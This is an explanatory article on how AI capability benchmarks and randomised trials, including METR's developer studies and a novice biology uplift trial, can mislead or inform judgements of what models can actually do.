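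In the November round, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but in the research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so it would be unwise to let them do the grading.

Readers have to trust Epoch's judgement of what counts as good work. Another organisation might accept a chart that Epoch's designers consider cluttered. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult but makes the average understate how much of the work models can do. If every task counted equally, adding one perfect result to the October test would have raised the score from 65% to about 68%.

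### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

Software projects have maintainers who accept or reject changes, so benchmark scores can be compared with their professional judgement. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, even after adjusting for how often they reject human work. By that estimate, a model that scores 60% would solve about 30% of the problems well enough for its changes to be merged. METR cautions that the finding does not measure the most the models could achieve, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

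Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around the same decision and released version 2.0 on October 27, 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how the previous version turned a maintainer's judgement into a score. Maintainers wrote a weighted list of requirements for each task, covering whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, whether the code is tidy, and whether it follows the project's conventions. Hidden tests supplied part of the evidence. Some requirements were *blockers*, and a change that failed any of them scored zero. Each task's score was the average of five runs.

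Suppose a model's code meets 90% of the weighted requirements in all five runs but breaks an existing feature in two of them. Those two runs score zero and the other three score 90%, for an average of 54%. A benchmark that checked only whether the new feature worked might have passed all five.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published. A FrontierCode score is a much better guide to how much checking the code will need than a score for passing tests, but readers have to trust the benchmark's lists of requirements. Epoch AI listed version 1.1 as having too little information to judge its quality. Cognition, which makes the benchmark, also sells Devin, an AI programmer that is one of the programs that can run the models in the test.

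### Consistency on easy questions

An assistant that usually gets simple things right can still cause trouble if nobody can predict its mistakes. On November 24, Kelly (2026) announced in *Humanity's First Exam* that Google had tested 18 models for this with 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question.

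The size of the fall depends on how consistently a model fails the same questions. If it always fails the same 3%, it will score 97% no matter how many times in a row it must answer correctly. If it has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try, its chance of answering a question correctly five times in a row is about 86% (0.97⁵). The measured drop therefore means that the models' mistakes were partly unpredictable. Someone could see a model answer a question correctly, rely on it for the same kind of question the next day, and get a wrong answer.

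Google's researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. These results therefore matter more to a business that processes scanned forms than to one that summarises emails.

The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. As with Humanity's Last Exam, selecting questions this way makes the test harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions. The 86% is evidence that such failures exist, but can't be used to estimate how often they occur in everyday use.

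### The effect of choosing different tasks

Two tests of professional work can give very different impressions of the same model, partly because they score unfinished work differently. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase sets projects that would take people several weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of messages, emails, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. No model met half of the requirements on 31 of the 91 tasks.

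A model can meet most of the requirements of its tasks and still very rarely complete a task in full. If it met each of 20 requirements 85% of the time, independently, it would meet all 20 on about 4% of tasks. Partial credit is more relevant to someone who plans to finish the work themselves, and the rate of complete success is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over the whole job.

The Remote Labor Index uses the stricter standard. Its tasks are freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people compare each result with one that a paid professional produced. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best model scored only 2.5% when the benchmark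 first appeared, so low scores on real work can go out of date quickly.

The choice of occupation matters too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes 206 tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis developed with 14 specialist data suppliers. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. Kan and colleagues left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to track the work for which the most advanced models would be most valuable.

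GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, even though Kan and colleagues considered it bad at software engineering. It had finished 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Both results can be right, since designing chips and designing charts are different jobs. A buyer should give more weight to the test whose tasks resemble their own, and a small trial on their own work may be more informative than either test.

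### What randomised trials add

All of these tests judge what a model produces on its own. Most people use AI as an assistant, so its value to them depends on how they use it. They may waste time correcting its mistakes, or get good results from a model that would fail without their guidance.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be misleading. Programmers who adopt a new tool early may already be faster than their colleagues, or may use it only on tasks that suit it. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who may use AI, or on which tasks. The two groups should then be similar on average in every other way, so a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the AI. The researchers also measure the outcome people care about, such as hours spent or experiments completed, instead of a benchmark score that may not be related to it.

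Trials are slow because researchers have to recruit people, wait for them to finish their work and analyse the results. Trials also need many participants or tasks, since people differ much more from one another than repeated runs of a program do. A developer can test a new model on a benchmark in a day, but by the time a trial is published, customers have often moved on to newer models.

### METR's trials with software developers

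METR ran its first trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. Because each person did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between programmers mattered less.

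The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

This result is a reason for caution about testimonials and surveys as well as benchmarks, because people may enjoy working with AI or find it less tiring, and mistake that for speed. But the 19% slowdown applies to experts working on large projects they knew very well, who had less to learn from an assistant than a newcomer would, and to models that were nearly two years old by December 2026.

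METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, more than 800 tasks and newer AI tools. In February 2026 it reported that AI seemed to have reduced the time needed by 18% for programmers who had been in the first trial (with an uncertainty range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

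METR considered even these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average of 30%. If the programmer keeps those four out of the trial for fear of having to do them by hand, the trial will find a saving of only 10%, even if the researchers randomise the other six correctly. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it. METR thought its figures probably understated how much AI was speeding programmers up, and decided to redesign the experiment.

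### A laboratory trial with novices

A model that can answer a benchmark's expert questions about viruses might help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work, or that person might still fail for lack of practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with harmless materials. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models from that period, while the other had only the internet.

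The main measure was whether participants completed a core set of the tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had registered this measure in advance, so they could not choose a more striking one after seeing the results.

AI may still have helped people in the trial, since the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For growing cells, the success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core set of tasks that, in a trial of this size, the main comparison would usually have missed the difference even if AI had doubled the completion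 rate.

The result is still informative for judging benchmarks. The models already did well on written biology tests, but most novices still could not complete the work with their help. Anyone relying on the written scores alone would have overestimated how much practical help the models gave.

The result depends on who took part. Novices may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers, while a trained biologist might get much more from the same models. The participants also had only a few weeks to learn how to use them. The models were more than a year old by December 2026, so the trial doesn't show whether current models would help more.
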